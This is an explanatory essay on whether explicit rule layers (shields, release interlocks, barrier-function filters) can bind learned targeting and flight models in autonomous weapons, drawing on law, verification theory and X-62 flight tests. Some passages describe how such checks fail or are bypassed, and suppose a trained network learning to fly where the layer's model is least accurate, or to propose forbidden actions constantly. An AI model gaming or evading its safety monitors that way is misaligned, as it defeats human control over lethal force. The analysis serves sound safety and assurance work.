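# Whether explicit rules can bind learned targeting models

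## What a rule layer is and where it acts on a learned model

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The definition covers both crude and advanced weapons, including mines and ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. A strike begins when sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of one type of military vehicle. Software that only recommends targets to people falls outside the definition, though it can use much the same recognition technology.

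Armed forces have put explicit limits on such weapons for decades. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how earlier American weapons compared each potential target with a stored library of approved ones and did not attack anything outside it. The weapons also had limits on how large an area they could search and for how long. One of them, a small flying munition called LOCAAS, could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders declined to field it because they feared unintended attacks, especially as the search area or mission time grew.

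In newer systems a learned model, which is software trained on data instead of programmed with hand-written rules, increasingly does the recognising that the library used to do, and sometimes picks the action too. People still set the system's configuration, the explicit parameters for permitted target types, areas, times and thresholds. A rule layer is any hand-written component that checks, limits or overrides the learned model while the system runs. The configuration is based on the rules of engagement, a military authority's directives on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the lawyer Tobias Vestner argues that such directives suit AI well because they can specify a geographical zone, time checks, targets to engage or leave alone, and the form of human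 control. The Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* reports on a workshop that instead emphasised adapting the rules to each context, assessing risks and training operators. Neither settles the technical question of whether such limits constrain what the whole system does or whether the model's learned behaviour gets past them.

### What training puts inside a model

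A learned detector takes in a camera image as a grid of numbers. It multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this over many layers. It then outputs boxes around parts of the image, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. One common formula starts from a final total z for each class and computes the score of class k as e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j, so the scores add up to one. Engineers call this score a confidence, but the formula does not tie it to how often the detector is right.

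A training program, rather than a programmer, sets a learned model's weights. In supervised learning, people label a large set of images, and the training program runs the detector on them, measures its error against the labels and adjusts every weight to reduce that error. A learned decision model, or policy, is also made of weights, but it outputs an action, such as turn, hold or release. In reinforcement learning, the training program runs the policy through many missions, usually simulated, scores the results and adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring actions more likely.

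An officer could delete an entry from the old target library, but a commander who wants a learned detector to stop mistaking fire engines for rocket launchers will find no line about fire engines to correct. Any distinction the model draws between them is spread across millions of weights, each of which also affects how it labels everything else.

A model generalises when it gives good outputs on inputs outside its training data. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes the usual way of testing this, in which data scientists randomly split one dataset into a part for training and a part for testing. Both parts then come from the same sensors, seasons and places, so a high test score shows that the model generalises within those conditions but not how well it performs in others. A difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of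 use is called a distribution shift.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article, describes an experimental US Air Force target recogniser. The program first received data from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost straight above. Major General Daniel Simpson said it was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, while its confidence was 90 percent. This is one officer's spoken account of one test, but it is directly relevant to configurations that set a minimum confidence, because a threshold screens out little when wrong answers have high scores.

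### One engagement, from sensor to release

A hypothetical uncrewed aircraft carries a camera, a satellite-navigation receiver and one guided munition. Its task is to find truck-mounted rocket launchers in a valley, and its commander has set six parameters.

| Parameter | Setting | What the check reads |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Rocket-launcher truck | The detector's label |
| Minimum confidence | 0.90 | The detector's score |
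| Permitted area | A rectangle of 10 by 6 km | Satellite navigation |
| Time window | 04:00 to 06:00 | A clock |
| Stand-off distance | 500 m from any protected site | The target's estimated position and a stored list of sites |
| Human approval | One operator, for each release | A signal from the operator's console |

A rule can act at several places in what military writers call a detect-to-engage sequence. For example, an aircraft's camera records a long vehicle beside a barn, and the detector outputs a box labeled "rocket-launcher truck" with a score of 0.93. Other software estimates the vehicle's map position from the box, the aircraft's position and height, and the camera angle. The decision model takes that estimate, along with the aircraft's speed and fuel, and outputs a proposed action, which is to fly to a point north of the barn and release a munition. Software checks the proposed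 action against the configuration. The operator then looks at the labeled image and presses a button to release the munition.

### Where a rule can act

Some rules act before the model runs. These conditions of use prevent the software from starting the detector outside the rectangle or before 04:00, and an order can add requirements on light, weather or camera angle. Robotics has a formal version of this, the operational design domain. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) defines it as the set of assumptions under which a safety monitor is valid, including the vehicle's dynamics, the disturbances it may meet and a given perception stack (the sensors and software that estimate the surroundings). Replacing the camera breaks the last of these assumptions. Conditions of use also let a commander limit distribution shift by keeping the aircraft to circumstances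 in which the detector has been tested. They matter legally too, because the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular object it will strike. The ICRC therefore holds that commanders must assess beforehand the lawfulness of every possible strike, across the whole area and period of activity, and that only strict constraints make this possible. Limits of sixty square kilometres and two hours leave fewer possible strikes to assess.

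Written instructions work only with models that accept text. In *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), software retrieves written rules of engagement for a checkpoint mission and supplies them to a large language model, and a component called JudgeLLM validates the resulting decisions. A model processes such instructions through the same weights as the rest of its input, so they shift its output but cannot by themselves prevent an answer that violates them. The detector on the example aircraft has no text input, so a commander cannot give it written instructions.

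After the detector produces its boxes, a class filter can discard all but those with a permitted label, usually above a confidence threshold. On the aircraft, the filter keeps only boxes labeled "rocket-launcher truck" with a confidence of 0.90 or more. A monitor can run alongside the filter to assess whether the model's output on a particular image is reliable, for instance by checking whether the scene differs too much from the training images. Some monitors are learned models themselves, so they need their own testing.

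A shield acts later, on the proposed action. It works out where the action would lead and blocks or replaces it if the result could be a forbidden state, such as a flight path into a no-fly zone. The idea goes back to an aerospace and control design called Simplex. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it, a capable learned controller proposes behaviour, a runtime monitor determines whether that controller stays in control, and a verified safe controller takes over when it does not. The safe controller need not be able to do the mission. On an aircraft, it might only be able to climb and fly home, which is enough to stay out of the forbidden state. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) distinguishes rules that list which actions are open in which context from constraints that name what must not happen. A shield enforces constraints,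 and under the right conditions mathematicians can prove properties of it.

The last place a rule can act is the interlock on release, a circuit or small program that lets the munition go only if it meets every condition on type, score, area, time, distance and approval. Its strength depends on there being no other route to the release mechanism. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes this "no bypass" condition explicit and shows how a sensible-looking shortcut breaks it. If the software waives a check whenever the model reports very high confidence, the model's own output can bypass that check, and no bound on the error rate holds. A rule that only restricts the model's suggestions to a certified set of actions does not cause this problem, because it can only reduce the allowed actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint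 and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "legal interlock" that evaluates legal instruments at the moment of each act, and discusses treating a military mission plan as one such instrument. The paper lists empirical validation among the open questions.

Training the model to behave differently is not the same as adding a rule layer, because training changes the weights and adds no check on the model's actions. Training also optimises the average score, so it can reinforce a habit that occasionally breaks a rule. Suppose the training score gives one point for each launcher destroyed and subtracts 100 for each release inside a stand-off zone. A habit that destroys an extra 0.2 launchers per mission and breaks the rule once in a thousand missions gains 0.2 points and loses 0.1 per mission on average, so training strengthens it. A larger penalty makes breaches rarer but adds nothing to block one during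 a mission. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, argues for an independent mechanism to authorise actions because constraints on expected cost cannot guarantee that each action complies.

The two methods can be combined. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) recommends training a policy with the filter in place and then deploying the policy with that same filter. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) retrain a neural controller while it is in service and let it regain control afterwards. In the traditional design, the simple controller kept control permanently once it took over. In both papers the guarantee comes from the filter or the switch, and the training improves how well the system does its job.

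### Measured rules, label rules and judgement rules

A rule's inputs matter at least as much as where it acts. Measured rules use quantities that instruments supply independently of the learned model. The time-window rule uses a clock and the permitted-area rule uses satellite navigation, and the detector's weights affect neither. These instruments also fail, and the ICRC lists spoofing among the dangers of armed conflict, but spoofing the navigation signal does not by itself fool the detector.

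Label rules, such as those on target type and minimum confidence, concern the model's own output. In full, the target-type rule is "release only at objects that the detector labels as rocket-launcher trucks", which is weaker than what the commander probably meant.

Judgement rules concern matters that no instrument on the aircraft measures and that people dispute even with good information. Examples are whether somebody has hostile intent and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage (the legal test of proportionality). The ICRC says that the definitions of combatant and military objective call for context-specific assessments and "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* takes a similar view from an engineering perspective. If discrimination and proportionality are hard to assess,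 they are also hard to turn into constraints.

Real rules mix the kinds more than they appear to on a configuration screen. The checkpoint rules include a ban on entering restricted zones, which would be a measured rule if it had no exception for a verified threat. They also require forces to keep a stand-off distance until they have verified identity and intent. On the example aircraft, the stand-off check uses a position that software computed partly from the detector's box. Human approval is also a mixture. The interlock can confirm that the operator pressed the button, but the operator may have based that decision on an image the detector had already labelled.

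### Conformance and compliance

A system conforms to a rule when it satisfies the configured rule by its own evaluation. It complies when the actual outcome satisfies what the rule was meant to require. A system can do one without the other even when no learned model is at fault.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 168 people. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times, citing CNN's sources briefed on preliminary findings, reported that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from intelligence that had not been updated to show the school. Former officials blamed outdated data supplied by people, and the Pentagon had given no official explanation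 when the article appeared. If that account is right, the missile flew to its assigned position, and a check of the impact point against the approved coordinates would have passed, even though the strike failed the underlying requirement to hit a military objective. The stand-off rule on the example aircraft has the same weakness, because keeping 500 metres from every listed site does not protect a clinic that opened after the list was compiled.

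### Two positions

Many engineers who build rule layers hold that the layer binds any model, whatever the model has learned. Wan and colleagues argue that the safety case rests on the gate, so developers may retrain, update or replace the model behind it without making the case again. On this view, a bad model misses opportunities because the gate rejects more of its proposals, but it does not cause violations. This is plausible for the permitted area, since a position outside the rectangle blocks release whatever the model's weights contain. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) provides experimental support from robotics. It tested one filter behind learned robot policies in eight pairings of policy and benchmark, using an exact simulator to predict the outcome of each proposed action. The share of safe runs rose in all eight, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one pairing it rose from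 65.7 to 91.4 percent, which still left about one run in twelve unsafe. No weapon in the field has an exact simulator of its surroundings.

The opposing position starts from that last difficulty. A rule layer needs a description of the world, and in many systems the learned model supplies it. Rober, Rose and How (2026) observe in *GUARDIAN* that existing safety filters typically assume perfect information about the system's state, a poor assumption when a neural network estimates that state and small disturbances can throw the estimate off. *Physical AI* warns that a shared failure of state estimation can disable the policy and its safeguards together. On the example aircraft, if the detector labels a flatbed lorry as a launcher with 0.93 confidence, the lorry passes the type and confidence checks, and the operator sees a picture that already carries the wrong label.

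Defenders of the layer can fairly answer that this objection applies to label rules but not to measured rules, and that designers can give the layer its own sensor. But the law's central requirement concerns what the target is, and neither a clock nor a navigation receiver can distinguish a launcher from a lorry. Wan and colleagues argue for the gate but acknowledge that if a launcher and a lorry under a tarpaulin produce the same readings, no gate can reliably admit one and block the other. It can refuse both, or the commander can avoid the problem beforehand by choosing an area with no lorries.

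## What the proofs guarantee, and the conditions they need

The claim that a rule layer binds any model, whatever it has learned, rests on theorems. For learned decision models, the usual starting point is the shield proposed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). Software computes this shield before the mission from a written rule and a rough model of the surroundings.

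### Building a shield

The rule must be a safety rule, meaning one that forbids something from ever happening. Alshiekh and colleagues write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Two examples are "the tank never overflows" and "a valve that has just opened stays open for three seconds". The model of the surroundings, which they call an abstraction, describes what could happen after each action. It can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the real surroundings might do.

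The software treats the rule and the abstraction as a game. On each turn the environment picks any event the abstraction allows, and the system answers with an action. The software starts with every state in which the rule has not been broken, then removes each state from which the environment can force a breach on the next turn. It next removes each state from which the environment can force the system into a removed state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the safe set, from which the system can avoid a breach forever, whatever the environment does. The software permits an action if it keeps the system inside this set.

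The safe set excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car speeding towards a cliff leaves the safe set once it can no longer brake in time, well before it goes over the edge.

In one example, a hot-water tank holds 100 litres, loses up to 1 litre a second, and gains between 1 and 2 litres a second while its valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never be empty or full. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second adds 6 litres and would fill a tank at 94. When the level is too low, the shield holds the valve open until the tank contains 4 litres, since three seconds with the valve shut could drain 3 of them. The learned controller's job was to save energy, and it did not have to learn these limits.

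Engineers can put the shield before or after the learner. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of permitted actions to choose from. A shield placed after the learner checks each action the learner proposes, and either passes it on or substitutes a permitted one. The learner can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked one it permits. Placing the shield after the learner suits a finished model that nobody intends to retrain, because the model needs no information about the shield. The software that checks proposed releases on the example aircraft also comes after the learner.

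### Why the proof ignores what the model learned

The system starts in the safe set. Every safe state has at least one permitted action, and the shield lets only permitted actions through. Each permitted action leads to another safe state whatever the environment does, so the system stays in the safe set. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner arrived at its proposal, so it would hold even if the weights were random or chosen by an enemy.

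Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield is no stricter than necessary. For every action it blocks, they construct an environment that fits the abstraction and all events so far, and in which allowing the action would risk a breach whatever the learner did next. Loosening the shield therefore requires better information about the world.

Some shields are only a few lines long. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) gives one for a quadcopter whose neural network sends a command c to the motors. The shield computes a simple command that the designers have verified, −0.48η − 1.29ω, where η is the craft's tilt and ω is its rotation rate. If c differs from this by more than 0.59, the shield sends the simple command instead. With a tilt of 0.5 and a rotation rate of 0.2, the simple command is about −0.50,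 so the shield allows a network output of −0.1 but replaces an output of 0.3.

This calculation does not use the network's weights. Shi and colleagues point out that a shield is often the only remedy when the network comes from an outside vendor who will not reveal its parameters, a common situation for military buyers. Across eight control systems, their shields corrected every unsafe command. They also sometimes overrode safe commands, though less often than an earlier method's shields did.

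### Barrier functions and the backup manoeuvre

Aircraft move continuously, and a table of their states would be enormous. Control engineers therefore often replace the table with a function h(x), where x is the state (position, speed, heading and so on). The function is positive when the rule is satisfied with a margin and zero at the limit. It is a control barrier function if, at every state on the limit, some available command stops it from falling.

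Consider a drone flying at 20 m/s straight towards a boundary 100 m away, with brakes that can slow it by 4 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is v²/2a, or 400/8, which is 50 m. A useful function is the distance to the boundary minus the stopping distance:

h = 100 − 50 = 50

If the drone flies on, h reaches zero 50 m before the boundary. Full braking from that point stops the drone exactly at the boundary. Under a rule that triggered braking only at the boundary, the drone would stop 50 m past it.

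In practice the filter starts braking earlier and more gently. A common version limits how fast h may fall, for instance to half its current value per second. At 100 m, h is 50 and may fall by 25 per second. It is falling by 20, so the filter does not intervene. At 90 m, h is 40 and the limit is 20 per second, so the filter begins to brake. If h reached zero, the filter would apply the full 4 m/s² of braking.

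Nobody has a formula this simple for a real aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which also reports tests on an F-16, uses a backup manoeuvre instead. The designers choose a manoeuvre that leads to a small region where the aircraft can stay safely for as long as necessary. On the F-16 the manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. During flight, a computer keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it began the manoeuvre now. It takes the lowest value of h along that path and checks that the path ends in the safe region. For the drone, the manoeuvre is full braking and the safe region is standing still inside the boundary. The smallest distance on the predicted path is 50 m, the same as before.

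The filter then blends the command from the pilot or learned model with the command from the backup manoeuvre. The backup's share is e^(−βh), where the designers choose β. If β is 0.1, the backup has under 1 percent of the control at h = 50, 37 percent at h = 10 and all of it at h = 0. The theorem holds for almost any source of commands, human or machine, provided that small changes in the state never make the command jump. An ordinary neural network with a numerical output meets this condition, but a model that picks from a menu of actions may not. A designer can instead give such a model a shield built from the game.

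### Five conditions

Both methods need the shield's readings to be correct. In one experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues trained a learner to play the submarine game Seaquest from screen images, but the shield took the oxygen supply, depth and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A weapon has to estimate such things. If an enemy shifts a drone's navigation signal by 60 m and the drone stops 5 m inside the boundary by its own instruments, it is actually 55 m outside, and its log shows no breach. Engineers can repair the proof if they have a firm limit on the error, for example by subtracting 15 from h when the position is never wrong by more than 15 m. They cannot do the same for a detector's labels, because an error such as labelling a lorry as a launcher is not a distance they can subtract.

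The model of the dynamics must also be accurate or conservative. Suppose the drone carries a heavier load than its designers assumed and brakes at only 3 m/s². A filter that still assumes 4 m/s² and intervenes only when h reaches zero allows full speed until the drone is 50 m from the boundary. The drone then crosses the boundary at 10 m/s and stops almost 17 m beyond it. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on their chosen model, which omits wind, and they attribute small overshoots of the F-16's g-force limit to a simplified actuator model.

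In an engagement, the dynamics include other people's movements. A stand-off check that treats protected objects as fixed works for a clinic but fails for an ambulance, which at 15 m/s covers 300 m during a munition's 20-second flight. A cautious abstraction would assume that any vehicle may go anywhere at high speed, but this can leave the weapon with almost nowhere to fire. A wrong abstraction can also make a shield fail completely. In the tank example, Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the cases the abstraction excludes into one "paradise state", which counts as a win for the system, so a shield in that state no longer blocks anything.

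Every action must pass through the layer. Wan and colleagues warn about shortcuts inside the software that bypass it, but an engagement can also bypass it outside the software. If the example aircraft sends a target's coordinates to an artillery battery, the interlock on the aircraft's own munition doesn't stop the battery from firing. Unless the munition accepts a recall signal, its release is also the last action the layer can block.

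The fourth condition is a safe fallback, which is easier to provide for weapons than for cars. Most limits on the use of force are prohibitions, and a weapon that holds fire violates none of them. Holding fire is therefore nearly always available as a fallback, and it requires no model of the dynamics.

Holding fire is not always safe, though. A ship may be lost if its gun does not fire at an incoming missile, and a convoy may be lost if its escort holds fire. A munition already in the air cannot hold fire, so its fallback is to turn away and hit empty ground, which takes time. If the recall signal takes 2 seconds to arrive and the munition needs 3 seconds to steer clear, the last chance to call it off comes 5 seconds before impact. No rule can then save a child who walks into view 4 seconds before impact.

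Fallbacks can also conflict. Singletary and colleagues combine several limits by taking the smallest of their h values, which works because one manoeuvre, the level turn, satisfies both the boundary and the altitude limits. If the only way out of a forbidden zone is a dive and another rule forbids descending, no safe fallback exists and the theorem does not apply.

Finally, the layer must be able to recognise a breach from what has happened so far. A separate body of theory covers this condition.

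### Which rules a run-time check can enforce

The theory began in computer security in 2000, when Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a program could enforce by watching another program's steps and stopping it just before a violation. Such a check has access only to the steps taken so far and the one about to happen, not to later steps or to what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that it can therefore enforce only safety rules, which are rules where every violation happens at a definite point and no later event can undo it.

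This excludes two kinds of rule that commanders might well want. Liveness rules, as computer scientists call them, require that something good eventually happens, such as "every strike will eventually get a damage assessment". There is no moment at which such a rule is broken, because the assessment could still come later. The other kind compares one run with others. "The model must not treat a person as hostile because of his age" depends on what the model would have done had he been older, which the record of a single engagement does not show.

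Adding a deadline turns an open-ended promise into a safety rule, because a requirement such as "an assessment within 24 hours" is broken at a definite moment. But a check that can only stop actions still cannot enforce it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, shows this by separating actions that a check can prevent from those it can only observe. One of its example policies forbids any login for three time units after a failure, which a check can enforce by refusing logins until that time has passed. Another requires a delivery within three time units of each request. A check cannot enforce this policy, because the breach happens through the passing of time, which the check can observe but not prevent.

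Both policies have military counterparts. "No release for ten minutes after a warning of friendly forces nearby" resembles the login rule, and an interlock can enforce it. "Engage an incoming missile within eight seconds" resembles the delivery rule. It requires an action, so an interlock cannot enforce it by blocking. A layer that can also start actions could enforce it, as the tank's shield does by opening the valve. But then the hand-written rule triggers the shot, and the commander has to trust that rule instead of the model to identify what is incoming.

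Shields can go some way beyond enforcing safety rules. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) build shields that also push a learned policy towards goals it must eventually reach, such as a charging station. The shield raises the probability of actions that make progress towards the goal, and the strength of this push can be adjusted, even during a run. The method needs a map of which states lead to which, and they test it on a simulated robot in a small grid. The method applies much more readily to a search pattern or a return to base than to a decision about a target.

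For choosing among rules in practice, Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a rubric with six criteria. A rule suits a run-time check when:

- the harm has to be prevented before the action, because afterwards is too late;
- a machine can observe the relevant facts before the action;
- someone can write the rule down crisply;
- applying it takes little social or ethical judgement;
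- mistakes are hard to undo;
- logs can show clearly what the check did.

Koch's example is a language-model program that orders supplies. A list of approved vendors and human approval for purchases above 5,000 euros both score high on the rubric. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly scores low, and Koch assigns it to designers, auditors and human reviewers. The rubric is a heuristic for business software, and Koch has not tested it on deployed systems. It still sorts the rules of an engagement quite clearly when combined with the theory of enforcement.

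| Rule | Can a run-time check enforce it? | How it fares on the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Release only inside the rectangle, between 04:00 and 06:00 | Yes | High on all six criteria |
| Release only at objects labelled "rocket-launcher truck" | Yes | High on all six criteria |
| Release only at rocket-launcher trucks | Only as well as the label matches the object | Low on observing the facts beforehand |
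| No release if civilian harm would be excessive | No, because no reading marks the breach | High on urgency and irreversibility, low on observation, crispness and judgement |
| Fire at an incoming missile within eight seconds | Not by blocking | High on urgency, but the check itself must fire |

Measured rules do well on both tests. Schneider also showed that several stopping mechanisms in a row enforce all their rules at once, so the area check and the time check on the example aircraft need no joint design. This does not hold for rules whose enforcement depends on manoeuvres, because their fallbacks can conflict, as explained above.

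A target-type rule written about the label is as enforceable as a time window. If the rule is written about the truck itself, it is still a safety rule in principle, because hitting a lorry is a definite bad event. But the check never receives the event that would reveal the breach beforehand. Koch's criterion for this problem, policy fidelity, is whether the translated control has kept the meaning of the original aim or narrowed it into a misleading shortcut.

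No one can write down a forbidden state for judgement rules such as proportionality. Koch makes escalation to a human the default for ambiguous or high-impact decisions of this kind. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, borrowed shielding from robotics to enforce soft norms while language-model systems run. Their systems make small talk, support autism therapy at home and help calm pupils in schools. An observer program compares each proposed response with written constraints and can filter it, regenerate it or redirect the conversation. This reduced drift into unwanted behaviour, but Ramnauth and colleagues claim no absolute guarantee, because the state of a conversation is uncertain and social norms are hard to turn into checks. Judging hostile intent at a roadblock involves both difficulties, with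 less time and worse information.

### The worst permitted action

Even when every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that the system stays in the safe set. It doesn't determine which permitted action the model picks. Suppose two boxes on the example aircraft pass every check, one around a launcher in an open field and the other around a launcher parked at a petrol station that is missing from the list of protected sites. The configuration permits both strikes. If training rewarded speed, the model takes whichever is nearer. A shield that interferes as little as possible leaves this choice to the model by design. When the shield must replace an action and the learner has supplied no ranking, the construction in Alshiekh and colleagues picks an arbitrary permitted one, without considering anything the rule omits.

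What the model learns to propose also affects how much depends on the five conditions. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to train a learner whose actions the shield corrects. One penalizes it for each forbidden proposal, and the other gives it the reward earned by the substituted action. Under either method the shield has to stay on after training, but the second can produce a model that constantly proposes forbidden actions. This would do no harm if the shield's readings were perfect.

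Suppose instead that the navigation signal is badly wrong in one mission in a thousand, and that this causes a breach only if the aircraft is at the boundary at the time. A model that goes near the boundary in one mission in a hundred breaches the rule once in 100,000 missions, while a model that flies along the boundary every time breaches it once in 1,000. Both models have the same rule layer, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from what they learned.

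A commander can respond by tightening the configuration. Schneider observed that enforcing a stricter safety rule also enforces any looser rule it implies, so a smaller rectangle or a longer stand-off distance never weakens the original limit. But the stricter rule also forbids lawful and useful actions, and in the extreme case it forbids everything. Tightening can make the worst permitted action tolerable when the danger depends on place, time or distance. It helps much less when the danger is that a supposed truck is something else, because the layer has no independent identification of the object on which to base a stricter rule.

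## Flight tests of rule layers on aircraft

The proofs concern a mathematical model of an aircraft, so engineers still have to test how a layer built on that model performs on a real one. Military jets already carry a simple rule layer, automatic ground collision avoidance, which compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Singletary and colleagues describe flying into the ground as the leading cause of F-16 deaths, and note that hard manoeuvres can leave a pilot unconscious or disoriented. The system needs the positions of the aircraft and the ground, and it gets neither from the pilot. The equivalent system on airliners, which protects against mid-air collisions, only warns the crew and recommends a manoeuvre.

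Taking over completely suits an emergency much better than a patrol along a border, where the aircraft would have to turn back whenever it came close. Guardrails, the blending filter from Singletary and colleagues, therefore shares control with the pilot.

### The X-62 tests of September 2024

The team and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested Guardrails at Edwards Air Force Base in California on the X-62 VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. Over five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, the team completed 14 test points, some of which required the pilot to deliberately push through a limit. As far as the team knows, nobody had flown a barrier-function controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before.

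The pilot gives two commands that matter here, a roll rate and a load factor (the force on the pilot in multiples of gravity, or g). Guardrails calculates what to send to the aircraft as follows:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup manoeuvre's command

Here λ is the backup's share of control, which reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set. Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 30 degrees per second towards a boundary, and the backup turn requires 10 degrees per second the other way. When λ is 0.2, the aircraft still rolls towards the boundary at 22 degrees per second. When λ is 0.75, the two commands cancel, and at 0.9 the aircraft rolls away at 6 degrees per second. The g limit is simpler, because the software reduces any command above 4 g to 4 g.

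| Limits in force | What the pilot did | What the instruments recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard, requesting far more than 4 g | Commands stayed inside the limits, but the measured load overshot by fractions of a g |
| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor | Both limits held, with some bobbing up and down |
| Area boundary | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew parallel to the boundary |
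| Area boundary and altitude floor | Flew at the boundary with the nose about 5 degrees down | Both limits held until the pilot took over and ended the test |
| Boundary, floor and g limits | Tried to break them repeatedly for 10 minutes | Boundary and floor held, with slight g overshoots |

In another test, all three kinds of limit interacted. The pilot descended from 22,000 feet while flying towards the boundary. After about 100 seconds λ began to rise, and the aircraft gradually banked to 75 degrees and turned parallel to the boundary. Between about 120 and 150 seconds the pilot tried to roll towards the boundary, but the layer prevented it. The pilot then turned away and regained control, before banking 75 degrees in the other direction and turning hard towards the boundary again with the nose dropping. The layer intervened a second time at about 180 seconds. By then the aircraft had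 also reached the altitude floor, and the pilot pulled up sharply. The layer allowed the climb but limited the command to 4 g. That was enough to stay above the floor, so the g limit and the altitude floor did not conflict.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, but only by ignoring small overshoots in g caused by the simplified actuator model. They suggest setting the commanded limit slightly lower to leave a margin. The bobbing occurred as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A steeper increase in λ would have reduced it, but the designers wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limits.

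Some tests also involved a rapid loss of speed, which the rule layer was not designed to prevent. Guardrails had no rule about speed, and its model of the aircraft left out changes in speed. The team proposes adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air.

### How much fourteen successes support

If a layer works with probability p in each independent trial, it passes 14 trials in a row with probability p^14, which is about 5 percent when p is 0.81. At the usual 95 percent confidence, 14 straight successes therefore support a success rate of only about 81 percent. Supporting 95 percent would take 59 straight successes, and supporting 99.9 percent would take about 3,000.

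Even the 81 percent figure relies on assumptions the tests did not meet, because the team chose the test points instead of sampling them from mission conditions. Several points also came from the same flight, and all came from the same aircraft. However, a pilot trying to cross a boundary tests the layer harder than an ordinary flight, which may never come near the limit. The results are therefore good evidence that the mechanism works on a real aircraft, but they don't reliably show how often it would fail.

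A human pilot also gave all the commands that the layer supervised. Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as suitable for AI controllers too, and its theorem covers most of them. A hostile pilot is a reasonable stand-in for a badly trained network, because both may steer straight at a limit, but a network's commands can change much more abruptly than a pilot's. Over millions of simulated runs against the layer, a network could also learn to fly where the layer's simplified model is least accurate, if doing so earned a higher score. A pilot would be unlikely to find such weaknesses in a few flights.

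### A neural network under a similar layer

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported simulations of a learned controller under a barrier-function layer, using a detailed model of the X-62 based on flight-test data. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew the simulated aircraft to hold a given altitude, heading and speed. The barrier-function layer used a much simpler model with seven variables. When the aircraft was on course towards another one, the layer changed the network's commands and the aircraft avoided the collision.

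This was a single scenario, and the network's task created little conflict with the layer. The simulator also ended any run in which the aircraft exceeded other limits, such as those on roll rate or the movement of its control surfaces. The proof did not cover these limits, so the team adjusted the layer's parameters until the aircraft stayed within them. They left hardware experiments for later.

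One of the team's simpler designs could make the aircraft accelerate, slow down or pitch, but not roll, which an aircraft must do to turn. When the simulated aircraft flew towards a boundary, the layer ordered it to slow to a stop in mid-air. The equations permitted this, and the aircraft never crossed the boundary, but no fixed-wing aircraft can do it. The team fixed the problem by including the rate of turn in the barrier function. A proof about a simplified model can rely on a manoeuvre that the real aircraft cannot perform, so engineers have to check for this separately.

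Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, analysed what could go wrong in a hypothetical flight test. A neural network would bring a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted leader, while a rule layer prevented collisions and kept the wingman inside the test range. They went through the signals in the system and asked how each could cause harm, for example if it were wrong, missing or late, or lasted too long.

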